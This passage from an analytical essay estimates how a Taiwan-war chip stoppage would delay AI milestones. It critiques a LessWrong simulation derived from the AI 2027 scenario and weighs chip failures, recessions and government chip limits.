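| Milestone otherwise due in | Chance that a stoppage comes first | Average delay if all progress needs added compute | Average delay if half does |
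|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% | 2 months | 1 week |
| 3 years | 14% | 5 months | 2 months |
| 7 years | 30% | 10 months | 5 months |

The average delay is smallest for the nearest milestones because labs are most likely to reach them before a stoppage begins. If half of progress needs no added compute, a stoppage that does come first would also delay near milestones by less. A lab six months from a milestone when the stoppage began would reach it in just under a year, about five months late rather than the full 1.4 years.

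None of these averages is an outcome that anyone expects. For the milestone seven years away, the average of 10 months combines a 70% chance of no delay with a 30% chance of a delay of nearly three years. A company would do better to make one plan for normal supply and another for a long shortage than to plan for a 10-month delay.

The average is more useful for deciding how much to spend on precautions. Suppose a second source of chips would shorten any stoppage from three years to two. For the same milestone, that would cut the average delay by about three months. A government could compare this reduction with the cost of the fabs, or with other ways to save three months.

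The comparison also depends on when AI automates coding. A commenter on *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* calculated that two of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* gave at most a 27% chance of this happening by January 2028. On those forecasts, a war in January 2027 would probably come well before automated coding. But the forecasts predate the speed-up at Anthropic, so the chance that automated coding comes first is probably higher now.

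### A simulation based on *AI 2027*

A 2025 LessWrong post, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, includes a simulation of an invasion. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) The post is mainly about which country would lead rather than how long AI would take. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the fictional American company OpenBrain has enough of a lead over its Chinese rival, DeepCent, to slow down and make its AI safe. The LessWrong contributor wanted to know whether a war would leave OpenBrain with enough of a lead to do this.

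The simulation adds up the calculations each company does, month by month, starting in May 2025.

| Input | OpenBrain | DeepCent |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per month at the start | 6.4 × 10²⁶ | 7.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Normal growth in compute | 3.4-fold a year | 5-fold a year |
| Gain from merging with national rivals | 2.5-fold, at the invasion | 2.5-fold, in May 2026 |
| Cut in new chips after the invasion | 18-fold | None |

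The 18-fold cut comes from assuming that American companies' new supply falls from over 90% of the world market to 5%. Progress is proportional to compute in one version and to the square root of compute in the other, where a company needs four times as much compute to progress twice as fast. In some runs, China also steals one of OpenBrain's models in January 2027, which lets DeepCent catch up with OpenBrain.

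If progress is proportional to compute, DeepCent catches up in total calculations after 37 months if the invasion comes in March 2026, and after 41 months if it comes in November. Forty-one months would end in October 2028, though the post gives December. If the American companies don't merge, DeepCent catches up after 33 months with a November invasion. If progress is proportional to the square root of compute, the United States keeps its lead unless China steals the model, in which case the lead shrinks to three months with a March invasion and eight months with a November one. The contributor concludes that any further trouble in the American economy could then end the lead or make slowing down too risky.

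Both invasion dates have now passed, but the bigger problem is that the simulation gives China far too much compute. The post says an invasion would leave both countries with only domestic chips, but the code never reduces DeepCent's supply. DeepCent's compute also keeps growing fivefold a year, even after it has merged with its Chinese rivals. In Dean's forecast, the world's compute grows only 2.25-fold a year and China's share stays at about 12%, so a company that already has most of China's compute can't grow much faster than that. If DeepCent grew 2.25-fold a year after its merger, it would have done only about a quarter as many calculations as OpenBrain after 41 months, whereas in the simulation it catches up. Even in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Huawei, the company's output only about doubles each year until 2030.

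The assumed recovery in OpenBrain's chip supply is also optimistic. The code cuts the company's supply of new chips to one-eighteenth, then immediately grows it 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, supply returns to its earlier level in about 2.4 years, but new fabs would probably take three to five. The 3.4-fold rate also assumes that OpenBrain's share of the world's compute keeps growing, even though it has already absorbed its American rivals.

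The merger has a surprisingly large effect. By the same formulas, OpenBrain would need 29 months to do 10²⁹ operations with neither an invasion nor a merger, but only 25 with a merger and an invasion in November 2026. The war seems to speed OpenBrain up because the simulation lets American companies pool their chips only if China invades. A fair estimate of the war's effect would compare futures with and without an invasion while keeping the companies' merger status the same.

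The square-root assumption has little support either. The contributor takes it from an estimate in *AI 2027* that quadrupling the rate of algorithmic progress would roughly double overall progress. That estimate is about better algorithms, so it can't show what quadrupling compute would do.

### What else the sums leave out

Both the simulation and the simpler calculation assume that every chip keeps working. The upper estimate from Meta's training run is that 9% of chips fail each year. At that rate, a three-year stoppage would delay AI by about 3.1 years instead of 2.8. Failures would matter more in a longer stoppage, as the chips aged and spare parts ran out.

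A recession could add much more to the delay. If it held up construction of new fabs for two years, a three-year stoppage would last five years and the delay would rise from 2.8 years to 4.7.

A government at war might also take chips away from AI labs, as happens in *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, a fictional scenario on LessWrong. A depression has already disrupted plans for fabs elsewhere when China invades Taiwan in late 2026 and TSMC's engineers destroy their own factory. Replacements will take more than four years. The US president then limits the share of chips that the AI lab OpenBrain can use, to leave enough for other essential work, while China pools its chips to catch up. By late 2027, new models are only slightly better than the old ones.

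The author calls the story only "semi-plausible", but the formula can show how much such a limit would matter. At 3.3-fold annual growth, losing half its chips would set a lab back by seven months. If the lab lost them just after pooling had multiplied its compute by 2.5, it would have only 25% more than it started with, equal to about two months of normal growth instead of nine.
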